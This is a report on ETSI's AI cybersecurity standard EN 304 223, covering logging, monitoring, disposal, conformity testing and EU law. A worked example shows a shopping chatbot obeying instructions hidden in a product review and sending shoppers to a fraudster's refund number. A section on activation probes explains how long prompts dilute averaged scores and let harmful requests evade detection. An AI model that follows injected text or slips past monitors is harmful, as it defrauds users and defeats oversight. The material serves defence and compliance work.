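System Operators must log system and user actions to support investigations, security compliance and vulnerability fixes. The standard doesn't specify what each entry should include or how long to keep it. For chatbots, the guide suggests recording metadata such as times, session numbers and response times, and keeping it encrypted for a year. It advises against storing full conversations, which may contain personal data, unless the company anonymises them or needs them to solve a problem.

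The standard only recommends analysing the logs, so a company can conform even if nobody reads them until something goes wrong. This is hard to reconcile with ETSI's (2026) argument, when it launched a separate standard on continuous assessment, that one-off audits were no longer sufficient for systems that change through updates and retraining.

ETSI also recommends tracking performance over time to detect changes that could affect security. In the guide, ETSI proposes no drift detection for the chatbot because nobody trains the model on users' prompts. That reasoning is weak, since the model company can change it for other reasons. Elsewhere in the guide, ETSI suggests tracking how often users need a human, which could reveal such a change. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on evaluating LLM applications, recommends running "canary" tests, a few fixed messages whose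 answers show whether the model's characteristic behaviour has shifted.

Two weeks after the switch to version 5, the retailer gets an alert. The share of conversations in which shoppers ask for an employee has risen from 3% to 9%. The logs show that most of these conversations concern one jacket and that the chatbot consulted the same product review each time. When an employee asks about the jacket, the chatbot replies that the maker has recalled it and gives a phone number for refunds. The number belongs to a fraudster, who hid instructions for the chatbot in the review. The retailer's filter blocked links to other websites but not phone numbers.

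The retailer removes the review, blocks unfamiliar phone numbers and tells shoppers what has changed. It also warns the logged-in customers whose sessions involved the review. It could trace the attack because it had logged which products and reviews the chatbot looked up. Times and session numbers alone wouldn't have been enough to find the cause. The retailer can log these lookups without storing the conversations.

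### Monitoring a model's internal states

A model calculates large sets of numbers, called activations, as it turns a question into an answer. Provision 5.4.2-3 recommends monitoring such internal states where this could help against security threats. For the fraud detector, the guide suggests monitoring how much weight the model gives to a payment's location. A sudden drop could mean that someone has tampered with the model or that criminals have changed their tactics.

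For LLMs, one practical method is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through Gemini 2.5 Flash, collected the activations from a middle layer and trained the probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe then scores each new prompt, and a score above a set threshold can trigger a safeguard. This adds very little computation because the model has to calculate the activations anyway.

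The best probes performed about as well as a separate LLM checking each prompt, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two produced fewer errors than either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. In this setup, the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to an LLM. Google has since deployed probes in public versions of Gemini.

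Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A simple probe averages its scores over all the tokens, so the harmless tokens in a long document can outweigh a short harmful passage. Suppose each harmful token scores 5, each harmless one scores −1 and the threshold is 0. A 40-token prompt with 20 harmful tokens averages 2 and triggers the safeguard, but a 10,000-token prompt with the same 20 averages about −0.99 and passes. Kramár and colleagues reduced the problem with probes that use the highest score instead of the average, but their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

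These probes are designed to detect users who want to misuse a model. Detecting hidden instructions in a product review would require different training examples. The retailer couldn't run a probe anyway, because it has no access to the model's activations. The guide allows "no action" when another party operates the model.

### Disposing of data and models

When a company shuts down a model or system, provision 5.5.1-2 requires it to involve Data Custodians and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". Old logs can expose customers, and an old system prompt can show attackers how the company's safeguards work. The provision doesn't mention deleting the model itself, although the principle's title refers to "data and model disposal". The guide's list for the fraud detector includes the model's weights. *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence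 Systems*, from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, more clearly calls for secure disposal of "data and model artefacts".

Under provision 5.5.1-1, a company that decides to transfer or share ownership of training data or a model must involve Data Custodians and "securely dispose of these assets", a phrase taken from the UK government's Code. Read literally, this would require a company that sells a model to destroy it. In the guide, ETSI treats the provision as covering "secure transfer and disposal" and suggests procedures for "securely transferring or deleting" data. The sensible reading is that the company should hand over the assets securely and delete any copies it no longer has a right or reason to keep.

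Deleting training data doesn't remove what a model has learned from it, because the deletion doesn't change the model's parameters. If a bank erased a customer's payments from its records, an attacker might still be able to use membership inference to find out that the bank's fraud model was trained on them.

The sure way to remove data from a model is to train a new one without it, but *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the alternatives, describes this as computationally infeasible in most cases. An older technique divides the data into parts called shards, so that deleting data requires retraining only for the affected shard. Developers have to set this up before training, so it is impractical for a finished model.

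Other methods try to remove the influence of unwanted examples from a model that has already been trained. One of them, gradient ascent, reverses normal training by adjusting the parameters so that the model predicts those examples worse. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) investigates how later training can undo the removal, and describes the results as fragile. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) also found too little evidence that a removal lasts through later updates or extends to data stored outside the model. EN 304 223 doesn't require any of these methods.

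A year later, the retailer replaces its chatbot with ordinary search and shuts the service down. Its Data Custodian could approve this list:

| Item | Action |
|---|---|
| Chat logs and metadata, including backups | Delete, except records that the law requires |
| System prompt, filter settings and saved test messages | Delete |
| Key to the model company's API | Cancel, so that nobody else can use it at the retailer's expense |
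| Chatbot's account on the order database | Close |
| Order records | Keep, because the shop still needs them |
| Conversations stored by the model company | Request deletion and written confirmation |

The last item works only for stored copies. If the model company had trained on the conversations, deleting them wouldn't undo the training, and the retailer couldn't delete another company's model. So before the first shopper uses the chatbot, the retailer has to settle whether the model company may train on the conversations.

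## How strict are the requirements, and can conformity be checked?

Of the 72 provisions in EN 304 223, 49 contain at least one requirement and the other 23 contain only recommendations. An assessor can usually check whether a company has the documents, plans and processes that the standard requires. Checking whether they are good enough is much harder, because the standard contains no pass marks, minimum quantities or time limits.

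### Counting the requirements

This table counts a provision as a requirement if the word "shall" appears anywhere in it:

| Principle | Provisions | With a requirement | Only recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Awareness of threats | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2. Design for security | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 3. Threat evaluation and risk management | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 4. Human responsibility | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Assets | 7 | 6 | 1 |
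| 6. Infrastructure | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 7. Supply chain | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 8. Documentation | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 9. Testing and evaluation | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 10. Communication | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 11. Updates and patches | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 12. Monitoring | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 13. Disposal | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 72 | 49 | 23 |

Four of the 49 also contain a recommendation (5.1.2-7, 5.1.3-1, 5.1.3-2 and 5.2.4-1). Others contain several requirements, and "shall" occurs 59 times in all, so an assessor's checklist would have more than 49 items.

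Most companies are subject to only some of the 49 provisions. Twelve place requirements only on Developers or Data Custodians, which leaves at most 37 for a company that just operates a finished system. Eleven begin with "If" or "Where" and apply only in certain circumstances. For instance, a Developer has to defend an API only if it offers one to outsiders.

The number of requirements under a principle is a poor guide to how much protection it offers. Testing has only two requirements, but together they forbid anyone to release or deploy a system without testing it. All six provisions on the supply chain are binding, yet the first requires only "secure software supply chain processes", which a company can interpret in many ways.

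The standard tends to require companies to have safeguards but only recommends checking whether they work. System Operators must keep logs but needn't analyse them. Data Custodians can specify security controls, but Developers needn't verify that the system includes them. Independent testing and new tests after a major update are also optional. Exceptions include the duty to test incident plans.

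### What an assessor could check

ETSI called the 72 provisions "trackable principles" when it published the Technical Specification in April 2025. While the European Standard (EN) was out for consultation, Hall, a British official, went further in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, writing that the EN would translate security principles into "clear, testable requirements" and make it easier to produce evidence for audits. But the upgrade to an EN did not make the provisions more testable, because it left the wording of every one unchanged.

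"Trackable" is a fair description, because a company can go through the numbered provisions and record what it has done about each. "Testable" is true of some requirements but not others:

| Requirement | What an assessor could do | What the standard leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities (5.2.2-4) | Read it on the company's website | How clear it has to be |
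| Release hashes of model components (5.2.4-1.2) | Recalculate a hash and compare | Which hash function to use |
| Log system and user actions (5.4.2-1) | Perform an action and look for it in the log | Which details to record and how long to keep them |
| Create, test and maintain an incident plan (5.2.2-5) | Read the plan and the records of the last exercise | How often to test it, and how realistically |
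| Test models before release (5.2.5-1) | Read the test report | Which attacks to try and what counts as a pass |
| Put "proportionate protections" in place for confidential model weights (5.2.1-4.2) | Examine the protections | What would be proportionate |
| Withstand adversarial attacks (5.1.2-2) | Attack the system | How strong the attacks should be and how many may succeed |

The first two checks take minutes, and two assessors would almost always agree on the result. Competent assessors could disagree about the same system on the last two. Suppose the outdoor clothing retailer's chatbot resists 96 of 100 hostile messages. An assessor who expects 95% would pass it and one who expects 99% would fail it, without either contradicting the standard.

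A percentage alone wouldn't settle the matter either, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 4%, an attacker has a 34% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts and an 87% chance within 50. Real attackers learn from their failures, which improves their odds, but the retailer could block anyone who keeps trying.

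The test is also imprecise. If the 100 messages are a random sample of possible attacks, four successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 1% to 10%. Even if the chatbot resisted all 100, the true rate could be as high as 3%. A usable pass mark would therefore have to specify the type of attack, the number of attempts and the harm that counts as a success.

ETSI has worked on these problems elsewhere. Its 2024 report on security testing covers how to generate test cases, "oracles" that decide whether a system has passed, and when to stop testing, according to *Certification and evaluation*, a catalogue of standards from the KIOS research centre at the University of Cyprus. EN 304 223 does not list that report among its 25 references, but the chair of ETSI's AI security committee pointed to it when he spoke about evaluation at a workshop in May 2025. Cadzow (2025), in *A view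 from ETSI TC SAI*, also warned that verifying the integrity of AI systems would not be straightforward, because the data is always changing.

### The case for flexible wording

The wording is vague partly because the standard covers such varied systems. One example in ETSI's magazine article is a hospital chatbot that gives health advice and schedules appointments. A failure rate that is tolerable in a shopping chatbot could be dangerous there. A single pass mark for both would be too lenient for the hospital or too expensive for the shop to meet.

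Less detailed requirements also help small organisations. A company with five employees can keep its inventory in a spreadsheet, while a large AI company needs specialised software. Detailed rules written for the large company could exclude the small one without making its simple system any safer.

Attacks also change faster than standards. If ETSI had listed the attacks that a system must withstand, the list would have started to go out of date before the national bodies finished their 90-day vote. Companies might have prepared for the listed attacks and neglected others.

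### The case against it

The main drawback of this flexibility is that customers can learn little from a claim of conformity about how secure a system is. Both careful and careless companies can claim to have "proportionate protections", and a customer can't tell them apart without seeing the details. An assessor can easily fail a company that has taken no measures, but has little basis for failing one whose measures are inadequate.

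Fewer than half of the respondents to the UK consultation thought the draft code had enough detail to improve security. The guide that the government commissioned in response contains some figures, but they aren't binding. ETSI also announced TR 104 159, which would apply the principles to generative AI and contain "more prescriptive specifications" where necessary. Because it is a Technical Report, it won't change what a company has to do to conform.

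The arguments for flexibility are good reasons not to set one pass mark for everyone, but they don't justify letting companies go without their own. ETSI could have required each company to write down, before testing, which attacks its system should withstand and what result would count as a failure. A hospital and a shop could then choose different levels, and an assessor could check whether each had met its own. The nearest requirement, provision 5.1.2-1, requires companies to document the risks and their plans for reducing them, but not to say what would show that a plan had worked.

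### Drafting flaws

Besides the confusing definition of Affected Entities, the leftover mention of "the voluntary Code" and the two cross-references that seem to be swapped, an assessor would have to work around these mistakes:

| Place | Flaw | Sensible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Principle 7 | Names Data Custodians among those it primarily applies to, but gives them no task | No duties for Data Custodians under this principle |
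| Principle 10 | Lacks the usual line on whom it applies to | The groups named in its provisions |
| Definition of "training" | Mentions only labelled data, although LLMs learn mostly from unlabelled text | Any training |

Most of these are only confusing, but the definition of "risk assessment" could change the result of an audit. ETSI defines the term as identifying, analysing "and mitigating" threats, whereas a risk assessment normally doesn't include mitigation. Provision 5.1.2-4 requires a risk assessment for every external component. A company that found a serious risk in a component and did nothing about it would comply with that provision under the usual meaning but breach it under ETSI's.

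ETSI probably intended the usual meaning, because provision 5.2.3-2.1 calls for mitigating controls and a risk assessment as two separate things. But a strict assessor could reasonably apply the definition as written.

An assessor could also miss a requirement in provision 5.2.2-3, for example by building a checklist from only the first sentence of each provision. Non-public training data may be present only in training and development environments, but this rule appears halfway through a sentence explaining why separate environments are necessary.

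### How ETSI made an earlier standard testable

ETSI has done similar work on the security of consumer devices that connect to the internet, such as cameras and smart speakers. The UK government published a voluntary code for these devices in October 2018. ETSI turned it into a Technical Specification in February 2019 and a European Standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. The test specification, TS 103 701, followed in August 2021.

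Under TS 103 701, a manufacturer states which provisions its device meets and describes how. A laboratory then checks whether the design, as described, would satisfy each provision and whether the device matches the description. For example, EN 303 645 requires that any password used after a device leaves its factory state be unique to that device or chosen by the user. The laboratory reads the manufacturer's description of how passwords are set, then examines a device to see whether it works that way. Each test ends in a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result.

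The method can also be used to test some vaguely worded requirements. EN 303 645 calls for "best practice cryptography", which sounds as open as anything in EN 304 223. Under the test specification, laboratories compare a device's cryptography with recognised catalogues of methods and check for known, feasible attacks. This works because cryptographers largely agree on which methods are sound. There is no equivalent list of reliable defences against prompt injection, so ETSI can't solve the problem of provision 5.1.2-2 in the same way.

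The earlier standard is also stricter about recommendations. A manufacturer has to record a justification for each one it doesn't follow, while EN 304 223 doesn't require an explanation.

Assessing the two products also takes different evidence. A laboratory can buy a camera and test it on a bench, but to assess the retailer's chatbot it would need to examine the retailer's staff training, contracts and logs, and perhaps the model company's records of how it trained the model. The retailer may have no right to see those records or to show them to an assessor.

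### The planned test document, TS 104 216

The equivalent document for AI is TS 104 216, on conformance assessment. In the introduction to EN 304 223, ETSI writes as if TS 104 216 already existed, saying it "provides guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems". But it was still in development on 15 January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026). It is also not among the four documents shown on the committee's page, ETSI's *TC SAI*, though that page may not list every publication. For consumer devices, the test specification came 14 months after the European Standard. If the same interval applied to AI, TS 104 216 would be published in February 2027.

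If ETSI follows the consumer-device model, an assessment of whether the retailer's chatbot can withstand attacks might have four steps:

1. The retailer lists the attacks it has considered and its defences against each.
2. The assessor compares the list with a public catalogue such as MITRE ATLAS and asks about anything missing.
3. The assessor checks that the defences exist and tries the attacks.
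4. The assessor decides whether the chatbot has passed.

The first three steps need no new wording in the standard. For the fourth, ETSI would have to set a pass mark, tell companies to set one, or leave the decision to the assessor, in which case two assessments could still produce different results.

Even a finished TS 104 216 wouldn't be compulsory, because the EN lists it only as an informative reference. An assessor could use another method and still issue a report on conformity with EN 304 223.

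### Continuous auditing under TS 104 008

In January 2026, ETSI published a separate specification on assessing AI systems, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008). It comes from ETSI's committee on testing methods, not the one responsible for EN 304 223. It describes a general procedure for checking an AI system automatically and repeatedly rather than, say, once a year. The checks can cover security, but ETSI also mentions quality, safety, transparency and governance.

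In this procedure, a company first chooses the standards or laws that its system has to meet. It then identifies the relevant risks and turns the rules into measurable requirements, each with a metric. Software collects evidence during development and operation, and the system's conformity status changes if the results change. The company can assess itself, bring in a third party or seek certification. ETSI's two worked examples are an assistant for support tickets that might leak personal data and a forecasting system whose data may drift.

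The retailer could apply the procedure to EN 304 223 by setting up two measurements:

| Requirement | Metric | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only necessary permissions (5.1.2-6) | Orders shown to anyone but the customer who placed them | 0 | 0 |
| Withstand adversarial attacks (5.1.2-2) | Share of 200 saved hostile messages that succeed | 5% | 7% |

The chatbot meets the first limit but exceeds the second, so the retailer would have to mark it as not conforming until the problem was fixed. With an annual audit, the retailer might not have noticed the problem for months. The first limit is easy to justify because no customer's order should reach a stranger. The retailer chose the second limit itself, and the chatbot would have passed if that limit had been 10%.

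Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute that helped to write TS 104 008, describes this conversion of complex rules into measurable criteria as central to the method. Its *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* also calls TS 104 008 the first specification that allows continuous, automatic tracking of regulatory requirements for AI. The conversion is the difficult part for EN 304 223, and a general procedure like TS 104 008 can't supply the pass marks that the standard lacks. But TS 104 008 does require a company to choose pass marks and write them down, which EN 304 223 does not.

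The method suits some requirements better than others. Software can test a chatbot every night, but it's hard to check automatically whether staff training is suitable or a disclosure policy is clear. ETSI's mandatory prerequisites for the method include technical expertise and infrastructure, which a small retailer may not have.

### Certification

EN 304 223 doesn't require an outside assessment, so a company can declare on its own that it conforms. A customer could also audit the company, or a certification body could assess it and issue a certificate.

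Some web pages suggest that such certificates are already available. For example, the iTeh Standards page that sells ETSI's text has a "Get Certified" box naming BSI Group, the British standards body, which also runs a certification business. The box looks like part of a general directory of certification bodies and isn't evidence of a scheme for this standard.

The British government wants a market for outside assessment to develop. Hall lists conformity assessment among the ways to spread the standard "without unnecessary burden". DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) has chapters on the challenges facing such a market and on how the government might intervene. Finland, Germany and Singapore use the consumer-device standard, EN 303 645, in security labels for products, which shows how such a market could develop.

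Without an agreed test method, anyone who certifies an AI system against EN 304 223 has to decide what most of the requirements mean in practice. A buyer should therefore ask for the report behind a certificate. The report should show which provisions the assessor examined, which attacks they tried, what result they accepted as a pass and which version of the model they tested. If the retailer's chatbot was certified with version 4, the test results may no longer hold once the model company switches it to version 5.

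## Does European law require the standard?

No EU law requires companies to follow EN 304 223. The EU has not cited the standard in its Official Journal under any law, so meeting all 72 provisions gives a company no presumption of conformity. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) sets cybersecurity requirements for some systems, but CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, are writing the standard for those requirements.

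### A European Standard but not a harmonised one

A document is called a "European Standard" because of how it was approved and a "harmonised standard" because of its role in EU law. The European Commission asks one or more of the three European standards organisations to write a harmonised standard in support of a particular law, and can then cite the finished standard in the Official Journal. Following the standard gives a presumption of conformity only after it has been cited there. ETSI (2025) acknowledges in TR 104 065, an analysis of how its work relates to the AI Act, that a standards organisation cannot publish a harmonised standard on its own initiative.

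EN 304 223 did not begin with such a request. ETSI doesn't mention one in the foreword, and the document has no annex linking its provisions to a law. ETSI lists the AI Act only as an informative reference. On the cover, ETSI labels the document a "European Standard", whereas it labels its draft for a different law, *Cybersecurity requirements for firewalls, intrusion detection and/or prevention systems* (2026), a "Harmonised European Standard". The Estonian catalogue lists "None" under related directives or regulations for EN 304 223.

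Any report that calls EN 304 223 a harmonised standard is therefore wrong. The mistake is understandable, because every EN harmonises national standards in the everyday sense, by replacing those that conflict with it. But a company that believed such a report might think it had already met the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

### What Articles 15 and 40 of the AI Act say

The AI Act's most detailed technical requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. These include many systems used in employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services, and some AI components of regulated products such as medical devices.

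Most of the systems discussed so far are not high-risk. The outdoor clothing retailer's chatbot only has to meet lighter duties, such as telling shoppers that they are talking to an AI system. A bank's fraud detector isn't high-risk merely because it assesses payments, since the Act exempts fraud detection from its credit-scoring category. But a chatbot that screens job applicants is high-risk, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), and so is a system that assesses people's creditworthiness. EN 304 223 has the same provisions for all of these systems.

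Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. The duty falls on the provider, which is usually the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name.

- **Accuracy:** The provider has to state the system's accuracy, and how it measured it, in the instructions for use.
- **Robustness:** The system has to cope as well as possible with errors and faults, for example by means of backups. If it keeps learning after release, the provider also has to limit the risk that biased outputs will become new training data.
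- **Cybersecurity:** The system has to resist attempts by unauthorised people to change its use, outputs or performance.

Article 15(5) lists the AI-specific problems that providers have to address where appropriate: data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial inputs, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model. Providers need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them.

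This is more specific than parts of EN 304 223, but it doesn't define how much resistance is enough. The measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a provider and an authority could easily disagree about whether a system complies.

Providers can reduce that uncertainty under Article 40. If a system meets a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal, authorities have to presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Providers don't have to use the standard, but those that choose another method have to show that it satisfies the law.

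Suppose an authority asks a company how its recruitment system meets Article 15(5). If the company followed a cited standard, it can present evidence of that, and the authority needs a reason to doubt that the system complies. If it followed only EN 304 223, it has to explain why its measures against each type of attack are sufficient, and the authority can disagree even if the company met every provision of that standard.

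### The standard being written for the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is preparing a cybersecurity standard at the Commission's request. The draft is prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*. Its stated aim is to support the implementation of Article 15(5), and an annex relates the text to the Act's requirements.

| | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
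| Author | ETSI | CEN and CENELEC |
| Requested by the Commission | No | Yes |
| Intended for | AI systems in general | High-risk systems, though others can use it |
| Subject | AI-specific and ordinary security | AI-specific security only |
| Acceptance criteria for tests | None | Has a clause on them |
| Status | Published in December 2025 | Draft, with publication planned for 12 January 2027 |

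The draft closely follows the structure of Article 15(5). Each of the five problems has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. Another clause covers threats to generative AI. The part on testing covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks and leaks of confidential information, and what testers should assume the attacker knows.

CEN and CENELEC also promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. This could fix the main weakness of EN 304 223, although a clause on acceptance criteria might still let companies choose their own pass marks. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the draft also lets the provider use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation.

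The work is late. CEN and CENELEC were due to begin the public enquiry, in which national bodies comment on the draft, by 27 August 2025, but did not start it until 7 May 2026. DIN, Germany's standards body, accepted comments until 15 July, according to its *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). Nannini and colleagues report that CEN and CENELEC decided to publish six of the most delayed AI Act drafts directly after a positive enquiry vote, aiming to finish by the end of 2026. The planned date for prEN 18282 is slightly later than that.

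EN 304 223 is a finished European Standard, but it has no legal role under the AI Act. The document meant for that role still carries a warning against calling it a European Standard. Even after it is published, it will give no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

### How EN 304 223 compares with Article 15

The provisions of EN 304 223 touch on everything in Article 15, but some of the most relevant ones are only recommendations:

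| Demand in Article 15 | Closest requirements in EN 304 223 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate accuracy, stated in the instructions | Explain limitations and failure modes (5.3.1-2.1) | No accuracy level or figures |
| Resilience to errors and faults | Withstand unexpected inputs and system failure (5.1.2-2); recovery plan (5.2.2-5) | No duty to limit biased feedback loops |
| Measures against data poisoning | Check and clean data (5.2.1-4.1); record the origin of public data (5.2.4-2) | Checking logs for signs of poisoning is optional (5.4.2-2) |
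| Measures against model poisoning | Assess external components (5.1.2-4); release hashes (5.2.4-1.2) | No specific check for backdoors |
| Measures against adversarial inputs | Withstand adversarial attacks (5.1.2-2); test before release (5.2.5-1) | No separate duties to detect and respond to these attacks |
| Measures against confidentiality attacks | Protect training data and model weights (5.2.1-4 and 5.2.1-4.2) | Checking what outputs reveal is optional (5.2.5-4) |
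| Measures against model flaws | Test before release (5.2.5-1); provide patches where possible (5.4.1-1) | New tests after major updates are optional (5.4.1-2) |

Accuracy is the clearest gap. Article 15 requires it and EN 304 223 doesn't, so conforming to the standard could never be enough to meet Article 15 as a whole. A recruitment system could reject half of the best applicants and still conform, as long as its mistakes didn't create a security problem. This isn't a fault in a cybersecurity standard, and prEN 18282 doesn't cover accuracy either.

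ETSI's own comparison, in TR 104 065, links each of the 13 principles to articles of the Act. It uses the Technical Specification, which has the same provisions as the EN. It links seven of the principles to Article 15: those on secure design, infrastructure, the supply chain, documentation, testing, monitoring and disposal. ETSI considers the provisions on secure design much more detailed than the Act.

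The comparison is only a rough guide. ETSI compared whole principles instead of individual provisions, and some of the results are surprising. For example, it linked Article 15 to the principle on disposal but not to Principle 5, which contains the requirements to clean data and protect model weights and has much more to do with resisting attacks on a working system.

ETSI also listed its relevant work for each article of the Act. For Article 15, it points to a specification on transparency and says that interest in metrics for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity is growing, but it doesn't mention TS 104 223. It does name TS 104 223 in the entries for codes of practice and voluntary codes of conduct, which are more natural uses for a voluntary baseline.

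The two documents also assign duties differently. A company that buys a finished recruitment system and uses it unchanged is normally a "deployer" under the Act. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to deployers, though they have other duties. Under EN 304 223, the same company is a System Operator and has to meet dozens of requirements to conform. Some of these, such as publishing a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, have no direct equivalent in Article 15.

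### Does the standard support the AI Act, as ETSI claims?

In its magazine, ETSI says that EN status means "alignment with European legislation, including the EU AI Act", and that the standard is positioned to support the Act's cybersecurity provisions, particularly for high-risk systems.

The first claim is weak because the upgrade to an EN did not change the provisions. The national bodies voted on whether to adopt the text, not on whether it satisfied Article 15.

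The second claim is reasonable if "support" means practical help. A company that followed EN 304 223 would already have a threat analysis, records of its training data, security test reports and an incident plan, all of which it could use as evidence under the Act. EN 304 223 could also complement prEN 18282, which leaves out the conventional security of the computers and software that an AI system runs on. It covers some of this, including access controls and secure software supply chains.

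ETSI warns, however, that conformity with one of its documents doesn't necessarily give complete assurance of meeting the corresponding article. The draft standard prEN 18282 has no binding references to other documents, so it doesn't indirectly give EN 304 223 legal force.

While they wait for harmonised standards, companies can look to guidance from national authorities. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The preface lists ISO/IEC 27001 on information security and ISO/IEC 27017 on cloud services as relevant international standards. Neither is specific to AI, so AESIA evidently sees some value in general security standards. The preface doesn't mention ETSI's standard, but that is little evidence of AESIA's opinion of it, because the guide is dated 10 December 2025, two days after ETSI adopted the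 EN.

EN 304 223 could still influence European law indirectly, as ETSI's earlier standard for connected consumer devices may have done. The Estonian catalogue's entry for that standard, ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2020), lists no directive or regulation either. A separate security standard for internet-connected radio equipment followed four years later, with an annex on its relationship to an EU regulation. This newer standard maps to ETSI's earlier one, according to iTeh Standards' *EN 18031-1:2024* (2024). A manufacturer that had followed ETSI's voluntary standard could probably reuse some of its work, but it still had to check its products against the new one.

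### When the rules for high-risk systems apply

The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so many older articles give the wrong dates. The change came in a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

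| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas, such as employment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 15 is among the postponed rules, so a company that sells a recruitment system has until December 2027 to comply with it, 16 months longer than under the original law. The European Union cites the late preparation of standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

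If CEN and CENELEC publish prEN 18282 on the planned date, companies will have less than 11 months to apply it before the first deadline, and the Commission also has to cite it in that time. A company that wants to start earlier can use EN 304 223, which is free and already final. It could sensibly begin with work likely to be useful under either standard, such as recording the origin of training data and testing defences against known attacks. It would then need to compare its measures with the final version of prEN 18282.

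Under the Omnibus, the European Union also wants the Commission to request standards to help companies comply with both the AI Act and other product laws when both apply. The new standards should build on harmonised standards that the Commission has already cited. This excludes EN 304 223 as a starting point for now, although ETSI could help to write the new ones.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity requirements for hardware and software products sold in the EU, whether or not they use AI. It takes full effect in December 2027. A company that sells an AI program for customers to install, or a smart camera that recognises faces, would normally have to comply. The retailer's chatbot is probably outside the Act's scope, because the retailer runs it on its own website and doesn't sell it.

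If a product is also a high-risk AI system, the two laws overlap. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act prevents some duplication, and the Omnibus adds the same rule to the AI Act. Suppose a company sells recruitment software that falls under both laws:

1. The company makes sure that the software and its own processes meet the essential cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act.
2. It issues an EU declaration of conformity, a formal statement that the product complies.
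3. Authorities treat the software as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the declaration covers them.

The company still has to meet the accuracy and robustness requirements separately. A declaration that the software conforms to EN 304 223 wouldn't have the same effect, because the rule applies only to the EU declaration.

ETSI has an official role under this law. In February 2025, the Commission asked all three European standards organisations to write standards for it. In August 2026, ETSI sent 17 final drafts to its members and national bodies for approval. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) lists the product categories, which include browsers, firewalls, password managers, smart home appliances and internet-connected toys, but none is for AI systems. Comment periods ended between mid-September and mid-November, depending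 on the product, and ETSI expected the final versions by December.

An AI function can still come under one of these standards if it's part of a listed product. For example, a toy maker might connect a doll to a chatbot on its own servers. The Cyber Resilience Act also covers remote data processing that supports a product's functions, so the maker would have to consider the security of the doll, the connection and the servers. The maker would most naturally follow the standard for toys. EN 304 223 could help with problems specific to the chatbot, such as prompt injection, but following it wouldn't give the maker a presumption of conformity.

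The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act appeared on 18 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, it sets out general cybersecurity principles for many kinds of products, from design to the end of support. More than 30 standards are in preparation, and those for particular products will build on these principles. Like EN 304 223, the first standard covers a product's whole life, but it isn't specific to AI. The Commission announced the standard's publication, but a presumption of conformity also requires a citation in the Official Journal.

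### The Commission's action plan of July 2026

On 7 July 2026, the European Commission presented an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. Its press release, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentions several laws, including the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the NIS2 Directive on the security of critical sectors. Neither the press release nor the Commission's web page on the plan, *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, mentions EN 304 223.

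This doesn't necessarily mean the Commission has a low opinion of the standard. The plan is mainly about how attackers and defenders can use advanced AI, for example to find vulnerabilities in other software, while EN 304 223 is about protecting AI systems themselves. The announced measures include an EU capacity for evaluating AI models, due to operate in 2027, and a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity. Companies that build such platforms could use EN 304 223 to protect them, but the announcement gives the standard no official role.

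### Contracts, public procurement and liability

A contract can make a voluntary standard binding. ETSI encourages this through its recommendations on external providers (5.1.2-7) and cloud contracts (5.2.2-6).

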